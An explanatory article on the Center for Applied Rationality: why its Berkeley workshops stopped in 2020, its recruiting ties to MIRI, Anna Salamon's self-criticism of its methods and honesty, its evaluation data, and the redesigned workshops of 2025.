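# Why the Center for Applied Rationality stopped its workshops in 2020 and restarted them in 2025

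## CFAR's workshops and how they stopped, 2012 to 2022

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches techniques for forming true beliefs and acting on one's goals. Its best-known product was the mainline workshop, a residential course of about four and a half days open to applicants from the general public. CFAR came out of the rationality community, a network of people who met through the website LessWrong and the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Many people in that network think advanced AI could kill everyone, and that fear strongly influenced whom CFAR taught and who funded it.

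Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Center for Applied Rationality*. Galef was president until 2016, when Salamon took over. CFAR's link to AI risk predates its founding. Salamon had worked since 2008 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit working on AI risk. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and in 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out what to do about it, according to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. A few trial "minicamps" followed in 2011 and 2012.

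### What happened at a workshop, and who paid

Participants and staff mostly lived together in one large house and talked during meals and in the evenings. Participants took classes in small groups and did a lot of the work in pairs. Rice and Naik cite CFAR's figures of around 32 participants for most workshops and up to 60 for some; earlier workshops had about 25. Participants began by listing their "bugs", things in their lives they wanted to fix, and then tried one technique after another on them.

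Some of the workshops' techniques came from outside CFAR. Trigger-action plans (TAPs), in which a person ties a specific cue to a specific action, came from academic psychology. Focusing, a way of putting a vague bodily unease into words, came from the psychologist Eugene Gendlin. CFAR's staff devised others. In goal factoring, a person lists the aims an activity serves and looks for better ways to meet each one. In double crux, two people who disagree look for a claim that both their opinions depend on, so that settling it would change one of their minds.

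CFAR charged $3,900 for a workshop from 2012 to 2020. In 2025, it calculated that this fee in 2012 was equivalent to roughly $5,500 in 2025 dollars. Participants who felt afterwards that the course had not been worth it could ask for a refund.

The first workshops worked only for people who had already read the Sequences. By the end of 2013, CFAR was reporting that a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher who hadn't read them had left happy. Later, a good part of the workshop income came from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In a December 2025 fundraising post for CFAR, Salamon wrote that these people had heard the workshops would make them better effective altruists. They balked less at the price because they counted it as a charitable expense.

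CFAR relied on donations as well as fees. Salamon wrote in the same post that a large majority of donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. The biggest institutional backer was the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had given more than $3.5 million by June 2022. Its *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* describes a first general grant of $1,035,000 over two years, made in 2016. The foundation was interested in the workshops mainly because they drew people towards effective altruism, and it gave the same reason when it renewed the grant in 2018 with another $1,000,000 over two years.

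CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and early 2020, including several kinds of event besides mainlines. At about thirty people each, that would make roughly 1,800 attendances. CFAR puts the number at about 1,900 and says in a footnote that some people came to several programmes, so the number of individuals is lower. CFAR (2025) lists 1,317 workshop alumni on its home page but does not say which programmes that figure covers, so the gap of nearly 600 is only a rough guide to how many visits were repeats.

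### How CFAR came to recruit for MIRI

CFAR's tie to MIRI began with side programmes. In July 2015 CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which lasted almost three weeks and which Open Philanthropy understood to have done relatively well at finding staff for MIRI. In December 2016 Salamon announced on LessWrong that CFAR would focus on AI safety. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2018 and was its curriculum director for a long time, later wrote that, judged by effort and curriculum, CFAR was mostly not a funnel into MIRI in those years. He added that a few programmes did exist to steer promising people there, and that staff at ordinary workshops "kept [their] eyes out" for others.

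CFAR and MIRI ran the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshop in February 2018, seven more that year and many in 2019. The workshops were for programmers, mathematicians and other technically skilled people, and the teaching was about half on rationality and half on making advanced AI safe. MIRI paid the direct costs and lent researchers to help run the workshops.

The CFAR instructor Adam Scholl wrote in a progress report (CFAR, 2019) that AIRCS was taking about a third of staff time by the end of 2019. AIRCS and the Summer Fellows together made up about half of all workshop output over two years. MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates, and twelve in all had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research. CFAR estimated that the workshops had played a real causal part in nine of those cases, but Scholl admitted that nobody could say with much confidence what the participants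 would have done otherwise. He also told donors that if they thought little of MIRI's research, they should think correspondingly less of CFAR's impact.

In October 2021 a LessWrong commenter guessed that CFAR was "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI". Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. Her answer fits the 2019 figures reasonably well, and it means that when the workshops stopped, more than half of CFAR's work depended on MIRI's need for staff.

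### From the plans of December 2019 to the sabbatical

Nothing CFAR published in December 2019 suggested that it would stop its workshops. Scholl expected 2020 to look roughly like the previous two years from the outside, with a similar mix of workshops and more recruiting for MIRI. In a question session on LessWrong that month, Salamon said she played quite a large part in CFAR's strategic decisions and probably would for at least another year.

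The staff openly acknowledged strains. Five of the thirteen long-term employees who had left said burnout was a substantial part of the reason. Instructors spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where the work took up nearly every waking hour. CFAR was therefore considering three sprints of three months each in 2020, with a month's sabbatical between them. One staff member said in the question session that the sabbaticals would also give staff time to catch up on the Sequences, since only five had read them, two had read about a third and two had read little.

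CFAR had enough money for about twelve months, counting grants still to come, and said its long-term institutional funding was uncertain. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy, its largest backer, ended its support with what it called an "exit grant" of $375,000, enough for about a year of operating costs.

The last workshops took place in early 2020, at least one of them in the Czech Republic, where CFAR had taught every year since 2017. The pandemic then made it impossible to bring thirty people together in a house for five days. On June 11, 2020, Scholl answered a question about this on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. He wrote that CFAR was on sabbatical and had already planned to spend a couple of months of the year that way. The staff were reading and studying, and had not decided whether to run online workshops, mentor people by video call or work for other organisations.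 By late September, CFAR had a trial coaching programme on its website. It ran no further mainline workshops for more than two years.

MIRI was changing course in the same months. It had started new lines of research in 2017. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that Nate Soares, its executive director, thought the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, and some of the staff who had worked on it were leaving. AIRCS had been finding people for this kind of research.

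### The reasons staff gave

Staff gave their explanations later, mostly in comment threads, and they were not all explaining the same thing. Sabien gave the simplest explanation in October 2021, saying that CFAR had done hardly any outward-facing work for two years "due to COVID". He had left before the pandemic, and had invited people who were still there to correct his account of the AIRCS years.

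Salamon added in a reply that MIRI had sponsored AIRCS to hire for particular research programmes, which no longer existed. She said this was the main reason AIRCS had not resumed once there were vaccines, though the virus had also played a part. She was still interested in running something similar if another group would cover the direct costs or lend researchers. MIRI's own announcement supports her account.

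It does not explain why CFAR was not running mainlines, though. Those had fee-paying applicants of their own, and Salamon acknowledged in May 2022 that some people would still like to attend one. She was not running any because she did not "quite have the fire" to organise them, or "quite have the stomach for it in some ways", even though she thought the old ones had given a lot of people real value. She suspected that CFAR had run into trouble common to self-help movements since the 1960s, and she wanted any later workshop to turn people's attention to the world outside their heads instead of fitting their habits to somebody else's plan.

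MIRI played an indirect part in the end of the mainlines. Salamon wrote in the same thread that in practice she had been working to help MIRI recruit and only to a lesser degree to develop an art of rationality. With MIRI mostly not recruiting, that was "no longer a viable model for impact", and she accepted this as one reason she turned to study and reflection instead of running mainlines at scale. Participants were still available, but the programme had lost its purpose for Salamon, who was best placed to restart it.

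Salamon's accounts from 2025 date the change earlier and make it sound more serious. In CFAR's September announcement of new workshops, she mentioned "something of an existential crisis in 2020". In December she wrote that she had hesitated mainly because she was unsure whether CFAR could stop doing things "to" its guests without listening to them equally hard. CFAR says on its home page that after early 2020 "we declared narrative bankruptcy". In the June 2020 statement, Scholl mentioned only a sabbatical and some undecided plans. Salamon may well have had these doubts then without sharing them, but the evidence for them comes from later recollection, and the pandemic is the only cause that staff gave publicly at the time.

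The pandemic explains why the workshops stopped in the spring of 2020. It explains much less well why they didn't resume in 2021 and 2022, when other residential events were possible again and CFAR itself was holding small ones. By then AIRCS had no sponsor, and no one wanted to run the mainlines. Nobody in these exchanges named money as the cause, and the exit grant had come before the lockdowns. Still, CFAR's donors had given largely because it recruited for MIRI, which probably didn't make a restart easier.

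### What was left of CFAR

In May 2022 a LessWrong user asked what was going on with CFAR and whether it was defunct. Its last large public communication had been at the end of 2019. "CFAR is not defunct," Salamon replied. She was writing from a small experimental workshop with nine other people, most of them adjunct instructors who normally did only a few hours of such work a year. She said CFAR had four core staff, including herself, all part-time and paid by the hour. She also said that there were no secret projects, and that nobody who wanted to work on human rationality should hold back because they thought CFAR was already taking care of it.

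Sabien, who by then worked at MIRI, thought "defunct" was a reasonable description of CFAR in 2022 compared with the years when it ran 5 to 15 workshops annually. He thought it was closer to true than false to say that CFAR was now just two people, although it still had its venue and some money. The two answers differ less than they seem to, because Salamon was describing a legal body with a house, a budget and a few people trying things out, while Sabien was describing the end of a regular public programme.

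What remained of CFAR ran on a model the staff called "platform CFAR", which Elizabeth Garrett, a long-time employee, had set up around 2020. Anyone who worked for CFAR or had completed its instructor training could propose a project and ask for money, the venue or collaborators. A telos committee checked whether the person had "telos" for the project, CFAR's word for strong personal motivation. It then authorised the funds and tried not to interfere, so nobody had to persuade the rest of the group that the project was good. CFAR also paid people by the hour to keep their work tied to their own motivation, because Salamon did not want people on salary filling their days with activity that vaguely resembled what CFAR was supposed to do.

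The rule also meant that CFAR stopped doing anything that nobody had telos for, "even things that were traditional, such as mainlines". So CFAR may never have decided to abolish the mainline workshop, which lapsed because no one came forward to run it.

One commenter in the thread objected that shutting down whatever fails to inspire anyone is a poor way to select for the most effective work, because a large share of extremely valuable projects are boring and the people doing them feel burnt out much of the time. The objection seems to have drawn no direct reply. The closest is Salamon's original answer, which called it plausible that CFAR "had to wind down before we can build freshly" and said that with the clutter gone there would be more slack in which to see what was worth doing. That defends the committee as a way of making room for new work, but it does not address routine work that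 has to be done whether or not it inspires anyone. CFAR's website was a small example of such work. Another commenter complained that the site gave no sign of what had changed, and three years later the instructor Davis Kingsley was still writing backdated entries to fill the gap, with an apology.

### Four workshops in the Czech Republic

In July 2022 CFAR announced four mainline workshops, to take place between September 29 and November 21 in a village about ninety minutes from Prague. Salamon had mentioned in May that Irena Kotíková, an adjunct instructor, kept saying she might run one there. Kotíková organised the four with John Steidley, which was more or less how the platform was meant to work. One of the two leads described the arrangement in the comments as a project by "CFAR developers" with a couple of core staff, and said, "I'm not CFAR".

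In the announcement, the organisers promised workshops that would be recognisable but experimental. Instead of listing bugs, participants would start from what they wanted and how they might move towards it. The organisers also planned to teach the limits of improved productivity. Attendance was free, partly because the material was new and partly because they wanted guests to feel like collaborators and not customers. CFAR later gave another reason, which was that the funding environment had been different when the staff planned these events. Some commenters objected to the workshops on safety grounds, citing CFAR's past handling of misconduct.

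All four Czech workshops took place. Kingsley (2025), in *2022 Czech Workshops*, called them successful and said they had "kept the fire going", but gave no figures for attendance or results. They did not lead to a regular programme. The July announcement had described the odds of workshops in California in spring 2023 as "higher than ever", without promising any, and no such workshops followed.

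These events fit poorly with some of CFAR's later accounts of its history. The September 2025 announcement opened with "about five years of hibernation", and an introduction to the December posts by CFAR (2025) says that the organisation was active from 2012 to 2020 and then "went pretty quiet until mid-2025". CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* (2025) correctly calls that month's course the first mainline since 2022. "Hibernation" fairly describes Salamon's absence from large public workshops and the lack of a regular schedule, but it is wrong as a record of when CFAR taught mainlines. CFAR taught none for about two and a half years, then held four workshops in eight weeks, then taught none for almost three years.

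## What Anna Salamon concluded about the workshops' record

Salamon gave her fullest account of the workshops' record in *Comment reply*, a 2022 post that answered another LessWrong user's question. In the May 2022 thread, she had likened CFAR's trouble to that of earlier self-help movements, and the user asked what trouble she meant and offered five guesses. She published her answer separately because it outgrew the thread.

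Salamon thought CFAR had got less far than one might have hoped towards a real art of rationality, one that helps people make progress on difficult things such as AI risk. Yudkowsky used the phrase "guessing the teacher's password" for students who learn which words earn approval without understanding them. Salamon reversed this to "guessing the *student's* password". CFAR's teachers could easily drift towards whatever participants responded well to, because the reward was immediate, while testing their way to techniques that worked was slow and brought much less approval. She also thought this drift damages people's ability to reason, which makes the drift harder for them to notice.

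Salamon labelled all this "personal guesswork" and said she had left out hedges that nearly every sentence deserved, to keep the post readable. She hadn't consulted most of the people involved and wrote mainly about her own part, so the post is good evidence of what she did and why, but weaker evidence about CFAR as a whole. Leah, an instructor at CFAR for a year, later wrote that some colleagues were clearly there because they saw it as their best way to reduce existential risk. That wasn't her own reason, and she said that goal shaped her view of the curriculum and the participants much less than it shaped theirs.

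### Uncertain techniques and mixed motives

Salamon offered four hypotheses, two of which came from the user who had questioned her. The first, one of his, was that it is hard in this field to tell which techniques work. She said this was because neither she nor anyone she knew could work out what the various parts of the mind are for. She had heard from several adults who had decided as children never to get angry, so as not to be like an angry parent, and had in effect cut themselves off from their anger. Few adults would make that mistake, but she thought many similar questions remain hard, such as whether it is good to become able to work far more of the time. Such errors are also hard to undo, because people have to judge the change with the mind they have just changed.

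One commenter didn't see a major problem with this, because people could learn many techniques, some of them useless, and later drop the ones that felt useless. That seems fine when a technique's failure is obvious, such as a reminder that people keep missing. But it doesn't help the child who gave up anger, who would probably have reported for years that the method was working.

Salamon next hypothesised that people often have mixed motives for changing their own or other people's minds. Participants may want to learn CFAR's techniques to feel cool, to belong or to win a teacher's favour. Instructors may want influence, and organisations may prefer recruits whose minds they can predict. She didn't think any of this had to be conscious. She also saw mixed motives within individuals. Many people asked for help to work more hours of the year on their current goals and to cut short their "pesky"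 depressions and burnouts. She read these requests as attempts to keep their current plans in charge, when boredom and downtime often let people's goals change for the better. Mixed motives do more harm where knowledge is poor, because people who don't know how the mind ought to work can easily be "honestly mistaken" in convenient ways.

### The missing outside test

Salamon's third hypothesis was that CFAR rarely checked whether its techniques helped with problems outside the classroom. Yudkowsky had warned about this in the Sequences. He wanted every teacher of rationality to have serious work in some other field, and to earn no more respect for teaching than for that work. CFAR kept a class if the staff found it convincing, students liked it and seemed changed by it, and the staff liked the changes. The staff looked at those changes again months or years later, but seldom asked whether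 anyone was making more progress on a difficult outside problem.

She gave several reasons why such a check is hard to keep up. Trying a technique on real work is slow, and the results are unpredictable and often unwelcome. Such trials also don't make a class more exciting, so an instructor who starts out interested in both real tests and popular classes will gradually spend more time on the classes. Participants' goals were less useful as tests than she had hoped. Many wanted to do well in a career, a relationship or public speaking, where people can often feel progress by getting better at influencing others or themselves. She thought "doing science" could serve as a test, but "being regarded as having done good science" could do so only partly.

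Nobody could find out within a useful time whether a class had made AI any safer. CFAR could quickly see whether people took up careers in AI safety, admired the staff or seemed likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon believed that she and some others responded to those signals, and that their work got worse as a result. She had hoped that fear of human extinction would focus people on what works.

However, some programmes that supported MIRI's research did feed back into the teaching, and Focusing gained credibility partly because researchers had made concrete progress with it. Salamon also disagreed with a commenter who compared a combined rationality and AI safety camp to mixing oxygen with hydrogen. She thought people could sometimes get usable feedback from working on questions such as what intelligence is, and that the two subjects could go together very well if people kept their motives clean,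 which she said CFAR had failed to do.

### Internal double crux on AI risk

Her main example was internal double crux, a technique she had invented in which a person holds a conversation between two parts of their own mind that disagree. Salamon led many people through a version lasting about 90 minutes, on whether AI risk is real. One side was the person's gut sense of what would happen, and the other was what they knew more abstractly. They could ask very basic questions, including whether a word like "AI" refers to anything at all. The two sides went back and forth until the person reached a view that both sides could accept. Salamon hoped this view was more likely to be correct because it combined everything the person knew.

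She had based the technique partly on how mathematically minded people read a textbook. Such readers may accept that a proof is sound without seeing why the theorem must be true, so they keep questioning themselves until they do. She designed the technique with good intentions. She thought people struggled to take AI risk seriously because of gaps in their general reasoning, and that CFAR should persuade them only by improving that reasoning.

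However, the exercise got a prominent place in AIRCS and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program in significant part because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. That is a poor way to choose a reasoning technique, even if the risk is real. The exercise would have produced converts whether it helped people see a real danger or helped them talk themselves into whatever the people around them believed, so Salamon couldn't tell which it did by counting converts.

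In hindsight she guessed it was often the second. People's more verbal reasoning tended to confuse or overpower the less verbal parts of their minds, even when the verbal reasoning was wrong. She described "Bob", who had burnt out badly while working directly on AI safety. After an internal double crux session with her, Bob happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He went back to the work and burnt out badly again a year or so later.

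Bob's case shows that a person can feel settled after the exercise and still be wrong, and that the part of him that was worried had a point. It doesn't show how often this happened, or that the session caused his second burnout, since he might have gone back anyway. Salamon said she had a number of similar stories about other people and other inner conflicts, and she relied on the whole cluster, but she gave no count and didn't compare them with cases that went well. One commenter remembered the teaching as explicitly warning against letting one side overpower the other. That may well be accurate, but it doesn't refute her complaint, which was about how people used the technique in practice. Her admission about why she promoted it is better evidence than Bob's case, since she knew her own reasons at first hand and had nothing obvious to gain by confessing them.

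### Impressing the recruits

At AIRCS, which was partly a recruiting programme for MIRI, Salamon tried to make the workshops impressive. MIRI's research was secret at the time, so participants couldn't judge it directly. She told herself that seeing how well the staff could think would at least give them some indirect evidence of the research's quality. She later recognised that she had started from wanting participants to trust her and the organisations she worked with, and had reasoned backwards to this justification.

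As a result, she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. On alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, she spoke up when she could defend what she took to be Yudkowsky's view or the correct one. She often kept quiet about views of her own that might look stupid, or that went against MIRI's position and were probably wrong. She also chose classes partly because they would make the staff look competent. Salamon called this "minor deceptiveness" of a pretty normal kind, but it meant that one of the most senior people in the room was hiding her confusion while the group was supposed to be learning to reason together.

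She described a related habit in *Narrative Syncing*. The title is her term for statements meant mainly to bring a group into line on how its members talk or behave, such as "We don't shout around here", rather than to describe the world, as "It will probably rain tomorrow" does. She thought narrative syncing was perfectly respectable when everyone can see what is going on, but a problem when people mistake it for information.

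Salamon's example was "Alec", a composite of several AIRCS participants, who asked her which careers would help with AI risk. If she answered honestly that she wasn't sure, and that no ready-made career was reasonably guaranteed to help, Alec became frustrated. If she told him to study machine learning and apply to safety organisations, he was satisfied and she felt "vaguely dirty". She came to think Alec was really asking which choices would make the community accept him as a committed member. He had some grounds for asking her, because elsewhere in the programme she was signalling that she helped decide who belonged.

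Salamon thought disguised syncing does harm in two ways. People update their beliefs on a social move that they mistake for a prediction. Others keep their doubts to themselves, because the group has come to treat disagreeing with what sounds like a factual claim as rude. In hindsight, she would have told Alec that the group had no approved answer and encouraged people to form their own views, and then shared her own view and said it might change. She noted that this reply also sets a group norm, but does so openly.

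The last hypothesis in Salamon's 2022 post, again taken from her questioner, was that causes tend to become cults, self-help causes especially quickly. She agreed, adding that if a group believes certain people can fix your psychological "bugs", and that anything in you that gets in the way of the cause is probably a bug, then people with power over you have a licence to put pressure on the details of your mind.

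She gave no example of this from CFAR, so the claim is less well supported than the rest. Her examples came mostly from academia, which she thought had evolved to keep people in academia, and from middle-class American culture, which she thought discouraged strange ideas. She didn't accept that the remedy was to stay closer to the mainstream. She suspected that CFAR had suppressed independent thought partly by copying mainstream management and public relations, and that the spirit of rationality had been stronger in the community of 2008 to 2010 than in the CFAR of 2018. She acknowledged that she might be getting defensive on this point.

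### What she added in 2025

In her December 2025 post for CFAR, Salamon wrote that in 2020 she had changed her mind about "something hard to articulate" concerning what kinds of organisation had any chance of making things better. She said that Michael Vassar, who had taught her a lot about rationality in 2008, played a considerable part in the change.

Salamon said she had been scared about AI risk all the time and had gone to the old workshops partly to "make progress" on it. She was most interested in participants who might do good safety research, give money, organise alumni or spread the group's culture. Someone with an unfamiliar craft or way of doing research might have broadened her outlook, but she was too tired to care much. She thought that she and other leaders had passed these preferences on to the alumni, and that this had made the whole community narrower. She also thought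 CFAR had claimed more authority about what was true than it had earned.

Salamon used to try to claim that CFAR ran in the best or most rational way available. Whenever someone publicly suggested an improvement, she felt she had to adopt it, refute it or arrange for people to know less next time, so that they couldn't criticise CFAR's plans. This helps explain why outsiders found CFAR hard to assess. In 2022 she wrote most about techniques that nobody had tested properly, but by 2025 her main complaint was that she and many of her colleagues had tried to influence guests without always listening to them with equal care.

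### What participants gained, and how CFAR measured it

In the 2022 comments, Salamon listed among CFAR's achievements that it had learned to run workshops where people often "wake up" and become more able to reflect and choose. She said the effect lasted about four days and often continued, more weakly, for several months. In 2025 she added that many guests had told her they made friends at the workshops for the first time since college, a decade or more earlier.

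Some readers thought she had been too hard on CFAR. One said it had got "quite far" and worried that people would remember her post as the story of how CFAR failed. He particularly valued the balance of the curriculum. People tend to underestimate how long a project will take and to undervalue distant rewards, and the two errors can partly cancel out. A course that corrected only the first could leave its students making worse decisions, so teaching a mixture that helps most people takes some skill. Another reader had stayed away because the workshops seemed "far too culty", but had read the 2019 handbook and still used several of its techniques.

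CFAR had also tried to measure the workshops' effects. In 2012 it randomised admission to its first minicamps, with 15 people admitted and 17 in a control group. Income, happiness and exercise did not visibly rise over the following year, but scores on brief measures of emotional stability and self-efficacy (confidence in solving problems) improved. The staff put off publishing the full results because they thought the trial was too small to be informative, and later called the delay a mistake.

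The main study came three years later. For *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys (2015) surveyed people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, first about a week before their workshop and again about a year afterwards. Of the 196 who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. Keys reported changes as *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation before the workshop. A *d* of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile of the original group.

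| Measure | Change after about a year (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 |
| Rate of picking up useful techniques | 0.34 |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Overall life satisfaction | 0.17 |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 |
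| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly, far more than chance would produce. But the study had no control group, so it can't show how many participants would have improved anyway. Keys explained that a randomised control group would have meant finding people who wanted to come and then making them wait a year. Most of these traits barely rise with age among people in their twenties, and participants who waited longer before the second survey had not improved more, which counts against ordinary personal growth as the explanation. Keys also worried that people might sign up at a low point and then recover. His only evidence on this was the guesses of five colleagues, who on average thought participants arrived in a slightly better state than usual.

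Nearly all the measures were self-reports. Keys advised readers to put less weight on the answers about planning for obstacles and about helpful emotions, because the workshop taught people which answers were desirable. The two largest effects in the table came from these two sets of questions.

The study also largely fits Salamon's later complaint. Keys wrote that it did not focus on how accurately alumni think or what they achieve in the world. He included four tests of reasoning errors, but on three of them the sample was too small to detect the error at all. The fourth was a logic puzzle that 34% solved before the workshop and 43% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So CFAR had decent evidence that its alumni felt better about their lives and work a year later, but almost none that they reasoned better.

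No stronger evidence seems to have followed. In the discussion *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a reader asked why CFAR's 2017 impact report had moved away from the 2015 measures. Dan Keys replied that CFAR was still collecting them, and that he was analysing a couple of years of data together because single workshops were too small to separate real effects from noise. CFAR doesn't appear to have published that analysis or any later controlled trial. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, written by a participant, still relied on the old survey and compared its work-satisfaction result favourably with the effect of antidepressants, about 0.3 over placebo. This comparison makes CFAR's result look better than it should, because the antidepressant figure excludes the improvement seen in the placebo group, while CFAR had no placebo group and couldn't make the same adjustment.

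### Was the task simply too hard?

A former CFAR employee replied that Salamon's hypotheses dealt mostly with CFAR's inner workings, and that a naive reader might conclude a better-run organisation would have succeeded. The employee argued that CFAR had attempted something extremely ambitious that was likely to fail in some way. There may have been few suitable people to find, and nobody knew how to recognise them. The training might take ten years to show results, in which case the students who seemed to improve fastest could have misled their teachers. Another commenter put much of the blame on CFAR's surroundings, because AI safety gives even less feedback than teaching rationality does and the Bay Area is unusually good at producing movements that seek influence.

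Salamon answered that she was trying to describe general obstacles and had used examples from CFAR because she knew those. That seems fair, as little in her hypotheses depends on the particular people who worked there. But the ten-year delay does add something, because if it is right, the outside test she wished for would have been nearly impossible for anyone.

Still, CFAR could have tried harder to build a faster one. One commenter had hoped for "rationality trials", artificial challenges that are hard to game and carry over to real situations. Another knew of no sustained attempt by CFAR to create them. He had the impression that lots of people had looked at the problem briefly, found it hard and moved on to something more promising.

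### What CFAR had promised the public

A longer argument began when a commenter assumed CFAR's mission was to bring rationality to the masses. Salamon said this had never been much of its mission, and that from 2012 on CFAR had concentrated on fairly small groups who might do the world a lot of good, for example by working on AI safety.

Other commenters found this hard to reconcile with what CFAR had published. One predicted that many people who knew of CFAR, perhaps more than half, would have agreed that its goal was "raising the sanity waterline", the community's phrase for improving how the general population thinks. They quoted CFAR's early website, which described a growing community of "tens of thousands" of students, entrepreneurs, researchers and others. The same text advertised research on the long-term effects of rationality training using randomised controlled trials, although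 the only such trial of a workshop that CFAR is known to have completed is the one with 32 people. A defender pointed out that the website also mentioned helping "aspiring young rationalists", a much smaller group than the public.

Salamon accepted that the "tens of thousands" counted somewhat against her. She conceded that CFAR's public statements had been "deceptive, in a fairly common but nevertheless bad way". The staff had many conflicting visions of what CFAR was for, and they avoided contradicting supporters who hoped it would do all the good things at once. When they wrote fundraising posts, they asked what would sound good and be true, but they should have asked what they were prepared to commit to. Salamon also wrote that she and some colleagues had drawn participants into ways of finding meaning that made them "easier to influence and control", though she wouldn't have put it that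 way at the time.

Salamon also later corrected her account of CFAR's history. Before CFAR existed, its planners had in fact considered reaching hundreds of thousands or even millions of people through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky had tried to write a lesson on sunk costs that a beginner could read aloud to a local group. By the first minicamps and the first fundraiser in 2012, the plan had mostly shrunk to teaching people willing to pay and practise. Salamon had liked this partly because it made CFAR answerable to its students, though she admitted the irony that much of its money later came from donors worried about AI. Some wider efforts survived, including a class at the University of California, Berkeley, and Galef's book *The Scout Mindset*, which she began while at CFAR.

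Two former staff members questioned Salamon's confession. One said they had tried unusually hard to be honest in their own public writing for CFAR, so the confession didn't describe it, and doubted that it described most of Salamon's writing either. The other, who worked there from 2017 to 2021, remembered many proper attempts to settle what CFAR was for, which failed because the staff never agreed. Both accounts could be right, since each person may have written sincerely about the CFAR they had in mind, but donors would still have had no way of knowing which version they were paying for.

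## What changed in the workshops of 2025 and 2026

CFAR returned to public teaching in June 2025 with a small trial in Berkeley. It advertised an "experimental mini-workshop" of about three days inside Arbor Summer Camp, where participants would share meals and evenings with some 300 other people. On a page for the camp, CFAR called the workshop a beta test and warned people not to expect much polish.

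On September 25, 2025, CFAR announced two full workshops, one for November 5–9 in California and one for January 21–25 near Austin, Texas. CFAR held both. In late December, Salamon published a long fundraising post and several companion posts about what had changed. She said the principles in these posts weren't promises, but that she would review them every three months and say publicly if she changed her mind.

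### The format and the classes

The new workshops were mostly like the old mainline ones. Guests still arrived on a Wednesday evening and spent about four and a half days in a shared house. According to CFAR, each workshop had roughly 25 guests, a dozen staff and volunteers, and eight hours of class a day. Most classes had about eight guests. CFAR had let the workshops grow once the old curriculum was stable, but it returned to about 25 guests because small classes make it easier to develop new material.

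About two thirds of the classes were old ones, including trigger-action plans, goal factoring, double crux and Focusing. Internal double crux was not taught. CFAR had already dropped it from mainlines shortly before the 2020 pause, and Salamon now thinks it often does harm. Leah, the former instructor, used to say she taught "defensive driving for your brain". When she asked how well that fitted the new CFAR, Salamon gave it perhaps five out of ten.

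CFAR calls the new third of the curriculum "honoring who-ness". Salamon said she had no technical definition of "who-ness" and offered pride, ego, spark and authorship as alternatives. She thinks that seeing people only as having beliefs and goals misses some obvious things about them. For example, people often have more energy after someone notices a detail they worked hard on, and much useful work stalls for lack of psychological energy even when there is enough time and money. Someone halfway through a game of Go has built up hopes, worries and questions that belong together, and it is a little sad when a phone call ends the game for good.

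Salamon pictures the mind as an economy of tiny "mindlets" that form businesses to do particular jobs. In this picture, recognition for good work helps keep those businesses from going bankrupt. The September plan similarly took the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of how an economy combines scattered knowledge and applied it to a single mind.

John Salvatier, a software engineer whom CFAR lists among its instructors, taught a class on pride, on the premise that taking pride in a craft makes it easier to do good work. In September CFAR had also proposed "surprise logs", in which people write down moments when their own actions or reactions surprised them, to become aware of more of themselves over time. Jack Carroll's class, Patternwork, used similar material. Participants looked for similarities between situations in which their reactions had been oddly strong.

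Preston Greene, a philosopher, taught about question substitution, the common mistake of answering an easier question than the one you face. Psychologists have studied it for decades, but Greene applied it to how people judge each other. Participants noticed and scored the easy questions they were using to judge someone, then talked to the person to see how far off they were.

On the fourth day, participants spent three and a half hours on Questing. They worked in pairs. For about ten minutes, one person, the "hero", worked on whatever they liked while the other, the "sidekick", helped as the hero directed. Then they swapped. Instructors ran short interludes between turns for people to pause and reflect. Older workshops had included similar activities, but Salamon said that many participants had left those feeling hurried or even attacked.

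One reader was puzzled that CFAR had kept the old format, and said that if they were starting from scratch they would also have tried weekly courses, individual coaching or clearly measurable experiments. Salamon replied that individual training was only part of what CFAR was trying to do, which was to create a social setting where people practise the skills alongside others doing the same. She said guests need about two days to settle in, which leaves another two for open conversation, and that in her experience seven days achieve only slightly more. She also recalled that around 2011 her co-founder Andrew Critch had tutored her in his techniques for hours without success. She finally understood them after watching him teach a class for an hour, partly because she wasn't being put on the spot and partly because she could see other people adapt the techniques to themselves. Her example is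 better evidence for teaching in groups than for having the group live together for five days.

### Who should bear the costs, and why

In CFAR's fundraising post, Salamon finally tried to state the main thing she had changed her mind about in 2020 as a principle: "No large costs without a feedback loop grounded in earned knowledge and caring." In other words, people who put time, effort or money into CFAR should have their own reasons for thinking it will help with something they care about, and be able to see whether it does.

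She gave several reasons for the principle. People learn more from their own mistakes than from other people's. A chess player learns much more from playing moves that look good to them than from playing a friend's suggestions, because they find out where their own thinking was wrong. She was also afraid that guests who got used to deferring to CFAR about "what weird things to do with their minds" would later defer to a cult leader, and said she spoke from experience. She thought that an organisation that relies on effort people have no good reason to give tends to develop habits and ideas that exhaust them. Without the principle, CFAR might work hard, do more harm than good, and learn little from it.

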